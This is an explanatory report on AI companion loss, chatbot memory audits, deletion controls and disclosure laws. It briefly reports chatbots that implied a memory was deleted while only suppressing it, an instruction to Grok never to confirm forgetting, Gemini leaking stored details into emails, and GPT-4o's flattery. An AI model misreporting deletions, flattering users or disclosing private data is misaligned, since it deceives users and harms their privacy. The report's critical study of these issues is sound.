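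Some people think OpenAI was right to retire GPT-4o. VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that the model was prone to flattery, emotional mirroring and reinforcing delusions, and that the campaign to save it was evidence of the problem. The campaign is weak evidence of that, because people also campaign to save libraries and television programmes. But grief doesn't show that a relationship was good for someone either. One woman told Sixth Tone that she had modelled her Doubao companion on her ex-boyfriend, exchanged over 35,000 messages with it, and found that it made her cling harder to the past.

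### Why some people keep trying to bring a companion back

The same update can devastate one person and irritate another. To find out why, Poonsiriwong and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab collected 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums about chatbots. They used an AI model to find posts about discontinuation and read about 800 themselves. They concluded that distress depends less on what technically changed than on how people understand the change.

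The more someone humanises the companion, the more the loss seems to hurt. People who gave it a personal name and called it a partner often wrote about heartbreak. Those who referred to it as "it" mostly complained that a service had stopped working properly.

People also differ in whom they hold responsible. Many separate the companion from the company that runs it, so they may think an update has trapped the companion without changing it. One user wrote that an upgrade to Claude had "possessed" her AI soulmate so that it couldn't speak to her as itself. People who see the change this way tend to attempt a rescue, while those who think the companion chose to leave rarely try to reverse the decision.

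The third factor is whether the loss seems final. People who thought the loss was final tended to look back on the relationship and move on, while those who thought they could reverse it kept trying. One user repeatedly loaded archives of old conversations and letters into a new chat, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and called this a "cyclical sequence of pain". The researchers draw on the theory of ambiguous loss, which holds that people struggle to grieve when they can't tell whether someone is really gone.

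This could continue for months. If the companion still exists somewhere, a failed attempt may only mean that the user chose the wrong prompt or the wrong app. A partial success, such as a familiar joke, is a reason to try again. The hope also has some basis, because Luka and OpenAI both reversed their decisions after protests. In October 2026, eight months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the model's supporters were still campaigning, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) ("Eight months after its removal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is still going").

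This seems to conflict with the Replika experiment, in which the chance to return reduced mourning. But people in that experiment read that they definitely could return, while the Reddit users only hoped they could. So a company that can restore a companion should probably do so quickly, and one that won't should say so clearly.

The Reddit evidence for this advice is fairly weak. People who think a loss is final have no reason to ask a forum how to fix it, so posts asking for help will come from those who think it's reversible. The study also used individual posts and didn't follow people over time, so it can't show that a firm "no" would have ended anyone's search sooner.

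### The people who don't post

Most of this evidence comes from people who were upset enough to write about the loss. People who weren't bothered and switched to another app probably left no record. Banks's 60 respondents volunteered through a forum, and the psychologist Rose Guingrich told Scientific American that surveys of companion users tend to attract a self-selected group. The r/MyBoyfriendIsAI analysis is even more selective, because it covers only the top-ranked posts on a forum for people in relationships with AI.

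Poonsiriwong and colleagues read 500 random posts from their collection and found that 10% discussed some form of discontinuation. Their AI model flagged about 28% of the full collection. Neither figure is the share of users who grieve, because their definition of discontinuation also covers payment failures and people who delete the app themselves.

Participants in the Replika experiment came from a general survey panel. Most thought of their companion as a friend and had no subscription, yet their average mourning score for a cold companion was 51. This suggests the reaction isn't confined to devoted forum members, although an imagined loss may feel quite different from a real one.

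A company could get much better evidence the next time it retires a model by surveying randomly chosen users before the change, a week after it and six months after it. The surveys would show how many people grieve, how long their grief lasts, and whether some are eventually better off, as the woman with the replica of her ex-boyfriend might be.

### Warnings and planned endings

The simplest remedy is to tell people in advance, and companies have differed widely in how much warning they give.

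| Event | Warning | What users could do |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | None | Go back from 24 March, if they had joined before February |
| Soulmate, September 2023 | A few days | Say goodbye |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | Continue with a newer model |
| Doubao, July 2026 | Nearly two weeks, then three months to transfer | Move characters to a sister app |

Notice gives people time to save their chats and say goodbye. A student called Li spent her last day with her Doubao companion, Scaramouche, going over their shared memories of fireworks and cooking. But she told him it wasn't the end and that she would find him again. The restaurant owner also knew the date, but she still lost her companion in mid-conversation. None of these studies compares short notice with long notice, so nobody knows how much notice is enough.

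A company may also have good reason to act fast when a feature is dangerous. That excuse is weaker for Replika, because the Italian regulator gave Luka 20 days to meet its requirements and its order covered only Italians' data. Luka could arguably have warned users elsewhere.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose planning the ending from the start. Their mock-up shows a companion shaped like a cloud, which people already expect to drift away. When the user has made progress, such as contacting a friend despite her anxiety, the app invites her to consider finishing. The companion may also suggest this, telling her that what she practised will stay with her. The app then reviews what she has achieved and holds a shared farewell, acknowledging the companion's value but stating plainly that it wasn't real. For model updates, they suggest running the old and new versions side by side for a while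 and letting companions mention the coming change.

They based this partly on the finding that people who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure more easily. But those people were presumably more ready to leave, and not all of them were happy afterward. A married man who uninstalled his app because he was spending too much time on it wrote that he felt "broken".

Nobody has tested these designs with users. A companion that proposes an ending could easily seem to have lost interest, which was the change that caused so much mourning in the Replika experiment. The plan also assumes the user has other people to turn to, and the researchers accept that some don't.

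### Moving the memories

If users have to give up an old companion, they may want to take its memories elsewhere. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a tool that Google released for this in March 2026. Gemini supplies a prompt for the user to paste into her old assistant, which writes out what it remembers about her. She pastes the result into Gemini and clicks "Add memory".

The tool would suit the daughter whose father died, because a new assistant would mostly need one accurate line about his death. It is less suited to moving a companion. The old assistant writes a summary of the user, which Gaertner says contains more of the system's interpretation than of the user's own words. A list of facts about the user also wouldn't capture the companion's way of teasing her. And the tool can't help once the old assistant has shut down, because that assistant has to write the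 summary.

Full chat exports preserve much more, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues want companies to provide them in open, readable formats. Even if no AI reads the file, having it lets people keep a record of the relationship and make sense of it. Some companions are difficult to export, though. Doubao let users choose chats to move to its sister app, Maoxiang, but 姜 reports that one graduate student couldn't move any because another user had created the character.

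Even a perfect export can't fully preserve a companion's manner, which comes partly from its instructions and the history in its context window, and partly from the model's weights. Users can copy the text, but the company keeps the weights. A different model given every old message may still answer in its own style.

In October, one GPT-4o supporter asked OpenAI to release the model's weights, without its training data or methods. According to 量子位, the supporter compared this to wanting the finished dish and not the recipe. With the weights, people could run GPT-4o on their own or rented computers for as long as they liked. They would still have to rebuild the memory, because ChatGPT's memory software isn't part of the model. Releasing the weights would also make GPT-4o's flattery permanent, since OpenAI couldn't withdraw or correct other people's copies.

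### Whether a rebuilt companion is the same one

Some users say rebuilding worked. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote one who "partially" reincarnated a companion on Gemini, and another whose companion started on GPT and is "now running in Kindroid", a companion app. In the r/MyBoyfriendIsAI posts, one person credited backups, custom instructions and a daily ritual with keeping a relationship intact through the move to GPT-5. This user also recommended telling the companion the old stories again, because each retelling "strengthens intimacy". Other people find having to repeat themselves one of the worst things about a chatbot that forgets.

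Others found that the memories weren't enough. Li created several new versions of Scaramouche, but all of them fell short. The woman with the replica of her ex-boyfriend moved her data to Maoxiang and also paid for another copy elsewhere, but it never felt the same. A third Doubao user gave up on Maoxiang because it had advertisements and the AI broke character too easily. Some of the people 姜 describes didn't try to move their companions because they believed that a companion with the same data would still be somebody else.

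A ChatGPT user with an "AI family" on GPT-4o reached the same conclusion before losing the family. The user wrote that the GPT-5 versions would have all the memories, but "they wouldn't be the same beings I made those memories with".

These accounts can't show how often rebuilding succeeds, but they suggest that success depends on what the user thinks the companion was. A user who identifies it with a name, a character and a shared past can move most of that to another app, but even complete notes can't restore it for a user who identifies it with a particular model.

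Expectations could also affect the result, because a user who knows the model has changed may look for differences. Researchers could test this by giving users two rebuilt companions with identical notes, one running on the original model and the other on a new model, without saying which is which. If users couldn't tell them apart, better exports might be enough to repair the loss. If they reliably preferred the original, much of the loss would remain even after the memories were moved.

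## Whether users know and choose what is remembered

People need to know what an AI remembers before they can move a companion's memories or delete an assistant's. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users "You're in control" five times in its documentation on memory, according to CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026). Researchers have tested this claim on real memories, which people could get until recently by asking OpenAI for a copy of their data.

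### Who starts a memory

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly from Europe and the United States. They had requested their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it. ChatGPT had saved a total of 2,050 memories about 65 of them.

To work out who had started each memory, the researchers searched for words such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget" in the user's last message before the save. They found a request in 84 cases, about 4%, and attributed the other 96% to ChatGPT.

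A word search would miss some requests, such as "from now on, call me Sam", and count some messages that aren't requests, such as "I can't remember my dose". But even if it had missed four out of every five requests, ChatGPT would still have saved about 80% of the memories without being asked.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same thing in a larger and quite different group, where 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates were automatic. They studied 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 766 of whom had saved memories. They searched for requests to remember something in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and accepted near matches to allow for typing errors and varied spellings. They chose the cut-off for a match after checking 200 messages by hand, because a looser one treated questions like "do you remember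 the news?" as commands.

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella counted 12,112 memories from 766 users, who were probably much the same people, and found signs that the user had asked for the memory in only 0.6%. The share depends on the method, but it is no higher than 5% in any of the three counts.

None of this shows that users objected. A vegetarian who mentions her diet while asking for a recipe may be pleased that ChatGPT remembers it, and none of these researchers asked the donors whether they had noticed or wanted the memories ChatGPT saved about them. To measure choice, researchers would have to ask people to guess what ChatGPT has saved about them, show them the saved memories, and count how many they would remove.

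### What the memories contain

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the memories by content.

| Content | Share of memories | Share of the 65 people |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, such as a name | 28% | 91% |
| Data the GDPR treats as especially sensitive, such as health or religion | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological content, such as a wish, plan, belief or feeling | 52% | 97% |

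CJR reported the 28% as sensitive data, but the figure for that is 7%.

The labels for personal data are rough. Two of the researchers labelled 100 memories by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. If the researchers also found personal data in 28% of memories, a program that always answered "no" would agree with them almost as often, 72% of the time. Agreement was much higher for the psychological labels, at 96% between the two researchers and 93% with GPT-4o.

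The psychological category is very broad, though. Nearly three-quarters of its memories record desires, which include ordinary preferences. One memory qualified because the user had used a metaphor, comparing their hair to a basket of bananas. Others are more intimate, such as a note that someone sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family.

Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users said. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure measures how many of a memory's words also appear somewhere in the user's history, and a long history will contain most common words. The history also included earlier memories, which ChatGPT had written. The overlap with the message that prompted the memory was only 47%.

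GPT-4o's ratings of whether each memory followed from the history are a better guide. It rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. Others were guesses, such as "User likes Nirvana" from the request "Give me bands like Nirvana". Most memories therefore seem accurate, but users didn't necessarily choose them.

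The findings conflict with OpenAI's statements most clearly on health. In 2024 the company said it had steered ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details" unless users asked, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). Only 25 people in Dash and colleagues' study had detectably asked ChatGPT to remember something, but about 35 had especially sensitive data in their memories. If the labels are right, ChatGPT had saved such data about at least ten people who never visibly asked it to remember anything.

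### How a passing symptom becomes a trait

Zaman and Hoque, who looked more closely at health, argue that ChatGPT turns temporary symptoms into lasting facts about a person. One of their examples, with identifying details changed, begins "User experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever".

The message behind this memory isn't printed, so suppose a man wrote one Monday in February, "I've had a dry cough and a bit of a temperature in the evenings since Friday. Should I see a doctor?" The saved version keeps his symptoms but drops the date they began and his question, and its present tense makes a four-day illness sound permanent.

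In June, long after he has recovered, he asks for a running plan. The model is given a memory that he "experiences" a cough and a fever, so it may tell him to rest. Anyone who opened his list of memories might conclude that he had a chronic lung disease. The memory "In February, had a cough for four days and asked whether to see a doctor" would be about as short and much less misleading.

Other facts go out of date in the same way. An Axios journalist who asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on its memories got one with a wedding ring, though the journalist was no longer married.

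Zaman and Hoque give several examples of symptoms becoming traits but don't count them, so it isn't clear how common the problem is. They also say memory disproportionately retains high-risk diagnoses, but their own totals don't support this. They rated 3.62% of conversations and 3.63% of memories as high or extreme privacy risks. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4.3% of those in memories.

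Their headline figure, that 41% of memories (2,899) contain health disclosures, is also doubtful. Most of these memories give details such as age or occupation. Only 1,291 memories scored above the lowest level of risk, which was meant for text with no personal health data, so more than half of the "health disclosures" must have received that lowest score.

### What the audits couldn't see

Both audits examined individually saved memories, so neither shows how background synthesis behaves. Zaman and Hoque quote OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 "dreaming" system and often call what they studied "background memory synthesis", but their donors' data dates from February, before that system launched.

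The newer system might do better by updating its memory of the man to record that he had a cough in February, but it could also do worse by combining details from many chats into a fuller picture than any one of them gives. It also makes less sense to ask who started a memory when one summary may draw on dozens of messages.

Auditing what is remembered has also become harder. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 OpenAI had replaced the list of saved memories with a summary as the default view. Users could switch back to the list, but as far as the researchers knew, exported user data no longer included the memories that both audits had relied on donors to supply.

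Researchers can also test the products from outside. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two people and gave them personal details, many of which a chatbot was unlikely to guess. During June and July 2026, they disclosed these details to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in ordinary conversation, then questioned each system in various ways to find out what it had kept.

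The memory users could view contained about 20% less, on average, than the systems had stored. Some of the difference may be information in old chats, which users can also find and read. The figure is based on only two invented people, so it could be quite different for real users. Still, it suggests that someone who carefully checks her memory settings may not see everything a chatbot can recall.

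Jarin and colleagues also tested what happened when a user only wanted help with a document or an email but pasted in text containing a phrase like "remember this". Copilot stored 25% more personal information, Claude 15% more and Gemini 10% more. Even some of the few "requests" in the two audits may therefore have come from text that somebody else wrote.

### What deletion removes

Suppose the daughter wants ChatGPT to forget her father's illness. Each control removes something different, according to OpenAI's current help page and its *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*.

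| What she does | What goes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the March chat | The conversation and any data from connected apps kept in it | A saved memory that came from it |
| Deletes the saved memory | The memory, once OpenAI's temporary log of it expires | The chats in which she mentioned the illness |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | Information that ChatGPT drew from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
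| Disconnects Gmail | ChatGPT's access to her email | Old chats that used her email |

Deleting the March chat and the saved memory might therefore not be enough. She would also have to find and delete any other chats that mention the illness, including archived ones; correct the summary; remove any hospital letter she had uploaded to her ChatGPT library; and disconnect Gmail if the hospital had emailed her. OpenAI explains these steps, but she has to do them herself, and if she misses one, the information could return.

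She also can't easily check whether she has succeeded. Like the summary, the list of sources that ChatGPT shows under some replies may be incomplete. She could ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but its answer may be wrong.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, tested several chatbots with her team in July 2025. She reports in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that the chatbots sometimes deleted memories on request, but at other times suggested that a memory was gone, then revealed when questioned that they still had it and were only suppressing it. She also quotes an instruction to xAI's chatbot Grok never to confirm to users that it has forgotten something.

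These tests are only weak evidence that deletion fails. Bogen doesn't say which products behaved this way or how often, and one reader tried to reproduce the result on ChatGPT and couldn't. A model has no reliable information about the software around it, so its claim to be suppressing a memory might be invented. The fact might also have come from earlier in the same conversation.

Jarin and colleagues provide better evidence. After they deleted everything they could, all five systems still revealed some of the planted details, including ones about health and self-harm, though far fewer than before. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to spread through its systems, so some of these details might have disappeared later. But users who delete a memory presumably expect it to be gone by their next chat.

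People can also ask a chatbot in plain words to forget something. In *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the privacy controls of six chatbots in late 2024 and early 2025. They concluded that such requests are flexible but often ambiguous. If the daughter types "forget about my brother", she may want ChatGPT to delete what it knows about him, or only to leave him out of the dinner they are planning.

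### Beliefs about what stays in one chat

Many people wouldn't think of deleting anything, because they believe a chatbot forgets each conversation when it ends. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports this belief among a substantial group of the users interviewed. One said that memory "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". Some opened a new chat to give the model a fresh start. Others thought of memory as part of the model's training data, and many admitted they didn't understand it.

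Other users make the opposite mistake. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people who referred to earlier sessions that the model had no access to. One user, who had forgotten an instruction they had given the model, asked it for a reminder and got the reply that it kept nothing between conversations.

Users who wrongly believe that a chatbot remembers something usually discover the mistake when they get an unhelpful answer. Someone who wrongly believes that it has forgotten may not find out for months, if ever. That belief may also lead her to confide more, as some people did with the "stranger" chatbot in Cox and colleagues' experiment.

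It seems unfair to blame users for believing that each chat starts afresh. That was true of ChatGPT in 2023, and it is still true for anyone who has turned memory off. For people who learned how a chatbot worked and never checked again, the belief became wrong when the company changed the product. Even Willison, the software engineer who objected to ChatGPT's "dossier", had to restart an experiment after realising that ChatGPT could tell from his earlier chats that he was in Half Moon Bay, California.

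These misunderstandings probably matter most on companion apps, which neither audit covered. In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues analysed 111 Reddit posts and their comments, and found that Replika users told their companions about their mental health, sexual preferences and personal lives. People who post about Replika are likely to be unusually attached to it, but they also have the most to lose.

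### People who never used the chatbot

The daughter's brother has perhaps the best reason to complain. ChatGPT may have recorded that he didn't visit his dying father. He wouldn't know about the record and couldn't correct it, even if he had stayed away because he was ill himself.

Garimella found identifying information about other people in 703 of the 12,112 memories, or 5.8%. These memories belonged to 205 users, more than a quarter of those with any memories. The information included children's names and ages, spouses' employers, the behaviour of former partners and colleagues' opinions of the user. This was a quick first analysis using AI labels, and Garimella says the results need checking. But the basic finding is unsurprising, since people often ask for advice about other people.

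Users sometimes paste in other people's words. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models protect information about several people at once, cites the case of a journalist who gave a chatbot other people's WhatsApp messages to help draft an article.

People have always discussed their relatives with friends or written about them in diaries without asking permission. If the daughter needed her brother's consent to mention him, she couldn't ask how to make up with him. That is a good reason to let her talk about him, but a weaker reason to keep what she said, because ChatGPT can help with the quarrel that evening without carrying it into later conversations.

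The comparison with a friend is also imperfect, because a friend who heard about the quarrel might meet the brother and hear his side, whereas ChatGPT's memory of him comes only from his sister. A company could in principle also hold memories of the same man from the accounts of his sister, wife and employer. None of these researchers found a company combining such memories.

The daughter can't consent for her brother, but designers could reduce what the system keeps. It could store "her brother" instead of his name, or record that she finds the subject painful without recording what he did. It could also delete details about other people sooner than details about her. She would lose little from these measures, but they would make the chatbot less useful to someone caring for a sick parent, who may want it to remember the parent's diagnosis and drugs.

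### The companies' case

Companies argue that automatic memory saves people from repeating themselves, and that users can see and change what it contains. The audits partly support them. Garimella found that about 65% of memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. Asking permission each time would also interrupt users often, since ChatGPT saved a memory about once every 11 messages in the conversations Dash and colleagues analysed.

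In January 2026, OpenAI's help page did disclose that ChatGPT might save useful details "without you needing to ask", so Zaman and Hoque go too far in saying that their 95% figure directly contradicts OpenAI's account. But the same page defined saved memories as "details you've directly told ChatGPT to remember", which describes about one in twenty of them. Someone who read only that definition would have misunderstood how most memories are saved.

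The stronger objection is that these disclosures and controls help only people who look for them. The typical memory may be dull, but Garimella also found one containing a database password and others listing psychiatric drugs with their doses. People with such memories have no particular reason to check, and it doesn't help them that most memories are harmless.

### What meaningful consent would require

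Consent to a memory means little if the user doesn't know it exists. Zaman and Hoque suggest that ChatGPT show a short notice in the conversation when it saves something about health, such as "Saved to health context: Hypertension", with buttons to undo or edit it. ChatGPT has shown notices when saving memories, but they didn't always appear when the researchers tried it. Limiting notices to sensitive subjects would keep them rare enough for people to read. When a system synthesizes memories in the background, there is no single moment of saving, so it would have to report what changed after each rewrite.

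People also need to be able to change their minds after sharing something, when it is too late to open a temporary chat. Many of the incidents that Xu and colleagues collected involved information that people needed to share to get help but didn't want the AI to keep. One participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) wanted to decide after venting whether the chatbot could use the conversation again. Another wanted to block certain memories for a while and restore them later. A button that excluded the current chat from memory, even after the user had said something private, would give the first participant that choice without affecting other memories.

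Dash and colleagues propose a tool that rewrites users' messages before they are sent. It turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 messages, it nearly always made the message less personal, and the researchers judged around 90% of the rewrites to be as useful as the originals. This could protect the brother as well as the daughter. But it makes users hide things to protect themselves from a feature they may not have chosen, and general questions won't work when the answer depends on someone's age or other drugs they take.

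Users would also need a realistic way to refuse. If the daughter can keep her father's death out of memory only by turning memory off, the system also won't remember the recipes and work projects she wants it to. Someone who leaves memory on under those terms hasn't necessarily agreed to everything it stores.

Finally, companies should ask again when they change what memory does. Someone who accepted a short list of notes in 2024 didn't agree to a system that reads all past chats, and agreeing to more personal replies doesn't mean agreeing to let an assistant share memories with other people. Jarin and colleagues showed in a small demonstration that this sharing can already happen. When they had Gemini send emails, it revealed stored details to the recipient at a rate of 31.9%. Some of those details were highly sensitive, and the recipient can keep the email whatever the user later deletes.

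## What companies should tell users about memory

People can't meaningfully agree to an AI's memory if they misunderstand what it is, and the word "memory" may mislead them. Nomi, a companion app, advertises "an AI Companion with Memory and a Soul". When the daughter's chatbot writes in September that it remembers how ill her father was, it is working from a stored line of text. Some critics think it is deceptive to call this remembering. Several governments now require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but users who know this may still misunderstand its memory.

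### Remembering and rereading

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a post for the law firm ZwillGen, Loomba and Leong (2026) write that when an assistant "remembers" someone, it is only rereading earlier content, "not advancing a relationship". They mention that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has compared a language model to someone with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories.

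When a person says "I remember", the listener usually assumes that the speaker was there and kept the fact because it mattered. Ray and colleagues' diary study suggests that people who are forgotten infer that they don't matter much. If people who are remembered infer that they do matter, a chatbot's "I remember" is poor grounds for thinking so, because the chatbot may have the fact only because an automatic process saved it. After an update, the chatbot and the user may share even less of a past. When GPT-5 read notes from someone's months with GPT-4o, it was reading about conversations it had not taken part in.

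In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) discuss memory as part of a broader criticism of companion apps. The apps use memory to build a profile of the user, which makes the companion seem more familiar. But only the user can be hurt, and the developer can change the companion's personality or add new charges without the user's consent. Muldoon and Parke argue that these products promise a mutual relationship they can't provide, while their makers profit from keeping people attached. Their argument is theoretical and leaves out general assistants such as ChatGPT, whose makers have different financial incentives.

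Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) hypothesise in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that an AI companion's near-perfect recall could create an imbalance that destabilises its relationship with the user. They also list deception as a harm in itself, and define it as being led to believe a falsehood by someone's wilful misrepresentation.

By that definition, "I remember how ill your father was" is only partly deceptive. The daughter described his illness, and the system has the information. But she has no reason to believe that the chatbot recalls the conversation as an experience or kept the detail out of concern for her. A doctor who reads a patient's file and then asks about her knee doesn't deceive her, because patients know that doctors keep notes. Whether a chatbot's wording misleads someone therefore depends on what she already assumes. The company chooses the advertising and much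 of the chatbot's manner, so it is responsible for any false assumptions these encourage.

A chatbot could avoid the problem by writing "In March you told me he was in hospital", which is accurate and gives the date, though some people would find it colder.

### Feelings that nobody returns

Defenders of AI companions reply that intimacy can be real to the user even if the companion doesn't return it. Mike's grief for his Soulmate companion didn't depend on believing she was a real person. People also grieve for fictional characters without being deceived. Knox and colleagues cite research in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, partly because users felt heard, so the benefit apparently doesn't require a listener with feelings.

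This is a good answer to the claim that such intimacy is fake, but a weaker one to Muldoon and Parke's main objection, that companies profit from attachment. Users can understand the system and still be harmed by it, just as a gambler who understands the odds can still lose too much money in a casino designed to keep him there.

Users who know that a companion is an AI can still be mistaken or uncertain about what the company keeps. Knox and colleagues reproduce a Reddit post by a Replika user who wrote "I know this is an AI, a program", but worried about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk. The user had read that deleting an account erased the companion and their whole history together, but other posts suggested otherwise. A clear statement of what Luka kept, and for how long, would have answered at least part of the question.

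### What the current laws require

The main laws differ in whom they protect and when a company must speak.

| Law | What the company must disclose | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | That the chatbot is an AI | No time specified | Anyone, if a reasonable person would be misled |
| California, SB 243 | That the chatbot is an AI, with a reminder to take a break | Reminder at least every three hours | Users the company knows are minors |
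| California, SB 243 | That companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Wherever people use the service | All users |
| New York, companion law | That the user isn't communicating with a human | At the start, though once a day is enough, and every three hours | All users |
| EU, AI Act | That the user is dealing with an AI | By the first interaction | Anyone, unless it is obvious |
| EU, GDPR | Why the company collects personal data, and how long it keeps the data or how it decides | When it collects the data | The person who provides the data |
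| EU, GDPR | A copy of the data | On request, normally within a month | The person the data is about |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. An earlier version would have required companies to remind every user that the chatbot isn't human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Technology trade groups opposed that version. The final law keeps the three-hour reminders only for known minors, and adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. The law firm Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025) says the law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies may want to give the notice even if they think most people will realise they're talking to a chatbot.

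New York has no such test. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), in force since 5 November 2025, requires companies to give the notice to every user of an AI companion, in speech or in writing. Both states also require companies to have a procedure for referring people to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts. Utah's narrower law on mental health chatbots requires a notice that the chatbot isn't human, protects users' privacy and restricts advertising to them.

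Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the notice starting on 2 August 2026. Knox and colleagues find it unclear how the rest of the Act treats companions. Regulators could class them as high-risk "emotion recognition" systems, but that category seems aimed at systems that analyse faces or other biometric data.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft that the country's internet regulator released for comment in December 2025 would have required providers to tell users that they were talking to an AI, and to remind them when they first used the service, logged in again or showed signs of dependence. Providers would also have had to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, let users delete their chat logs, and handle the withdrawal of features properly, for instance by giving notice in advance. The final rules may differ from the draft, so companies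 may not have to meet all of these requirements.

### Whether any of them covers memory

Both American companion laws require a notice, but neither requires a company to tell adults what its chatbot will remember or forget, or what the company stores. This is odd, because both laws use continuity to decide which products they cover. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by its "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". New York's law defines an AI companion partly by whether it retains information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation.

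If the daughter used a companion app in New York, the law would require the app to tell her every day that she wasn't talking to a human. The app could comply without telling her that it had kept a record of the quarrel with her brother. The notice required by the AI Act doesn't have to mention memory either.

The GDPR comes closest to requiring companies to disclose memory. When a company collects personal data, it has to explain what it does with the data, and a user can later ask for a copy, have mistakes corrected and request erasure. Loomba and Leong argue that apps typically keep what they save about users in searchable storage, where these rights are easier to apply than to what a model learned in training. They add that California's general privacy law covers inferences used to profile someone. If a chatbot wrongly concluded that the daughter still resented her brother, that conclusion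 could be regulated just like anything she had typed.

As far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, ChatGPT's data export stopped including memories in 2026. A European user could arguably still obtain them with a formal access request, since a summary of someone's life is personal data even if the export omits it.

But most users will never make a formal request, and the answer would cover what the company stores, not what the model can recall. A complete copy of the daughter's data would include the March chat, but she couldn't learn from it whether the chatbot was likely to bring up that chat on Father's Day. The right to erasure also has exceptions, including for data a company needs for legal claims. And the right of access doesn't require the company to warn her that an update could change a companion she has grown attached to.

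AI laws mostly require companies to say that a chatbot is an AI. Data protection law requires them to disclose what they store, in general terms at first and in detail on request. China's draft came closest to covering the loss of a companion by requiring companies to announce a withdrawal, but a warning at the start would be more useful to users who are already attached by the time of the announcement.

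### New York's limit on using a minor's memories

A newer New York law covers memory, but it restricts the use of memories instead of requiring companies to disclose them. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans 12 kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s from 1 January 2027. One banned feature is the use of information about a user's health, well-being or "matters personal to the user" that the chatbot acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session.

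If a 15-year-old told a chatbot on Monday that her parents were divorcing, the law would bar it from using that fact on Tuesday, even to avoid suggesting a family holiday. The law applies to almost any chatbot that holds open-ended conversations, including ChatGPT and Replika. It also affects adults who haven't gone through an age check, because a company may offer this kind of memory only after using an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor.

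According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Governor Kathy Hochul said when she signed the bill on 28 October 2026 that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health. But the bill bans using this information, not keeping it. A chatbot could therefore seem to have forgotten the divorce while the company still had Monday's conversation, and the law doesn't require anyone to tell the girl that the company still has it. The law might even strengthen the common, mistaken belief that whatever a chatbot doesn't mention has been deleted.

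The memory rule also has no exception for emergencies. Read literally, it would stop a chatbot from using Monday's mention of suicidal thoughts to interpret an ambiguous message on Wednesday. OpenAI's safety summaries are designed to make that kind of connection. New York's older law requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, but a company could do that by checking each message separately. The attorney general can issue regulations under the new law and may be able to resolve the conflict.

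The law's bans on flattery and on anything framed as the chatbot's personal opinion are just as broad. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

California took a different approach in September 2026. Its new legislation makes companies assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and undergo independent audits. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the package also limits chatbot sessions. An audit could examine how a chatbot uses what it remembers about children, which would probably reveal more than a company's own notice. By July, 12 states had passed some kind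 of chatbot safety law. Gluck thinks states are moving from basic disclosure to regulating how chatbots work. That may protect children better, but it leaves adults who use companion chatbots with little beyond the original notices.

### Enforcement so far

In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of the AI companion Replika, €5 million. It had ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data two years earlier. The authority found that Luka hadn't identified a legal basis for its use of people's data, that its privacy policy was inadequate and that it had no system for checking users' ages at the time of the original order. It also opened an investigation into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika. The finding on the privacy policy shows that regulators can punish a company for explaining its data practices badly. But even a good privacy policy wouldn't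 have to explain which details a companion could recall in a later chat.

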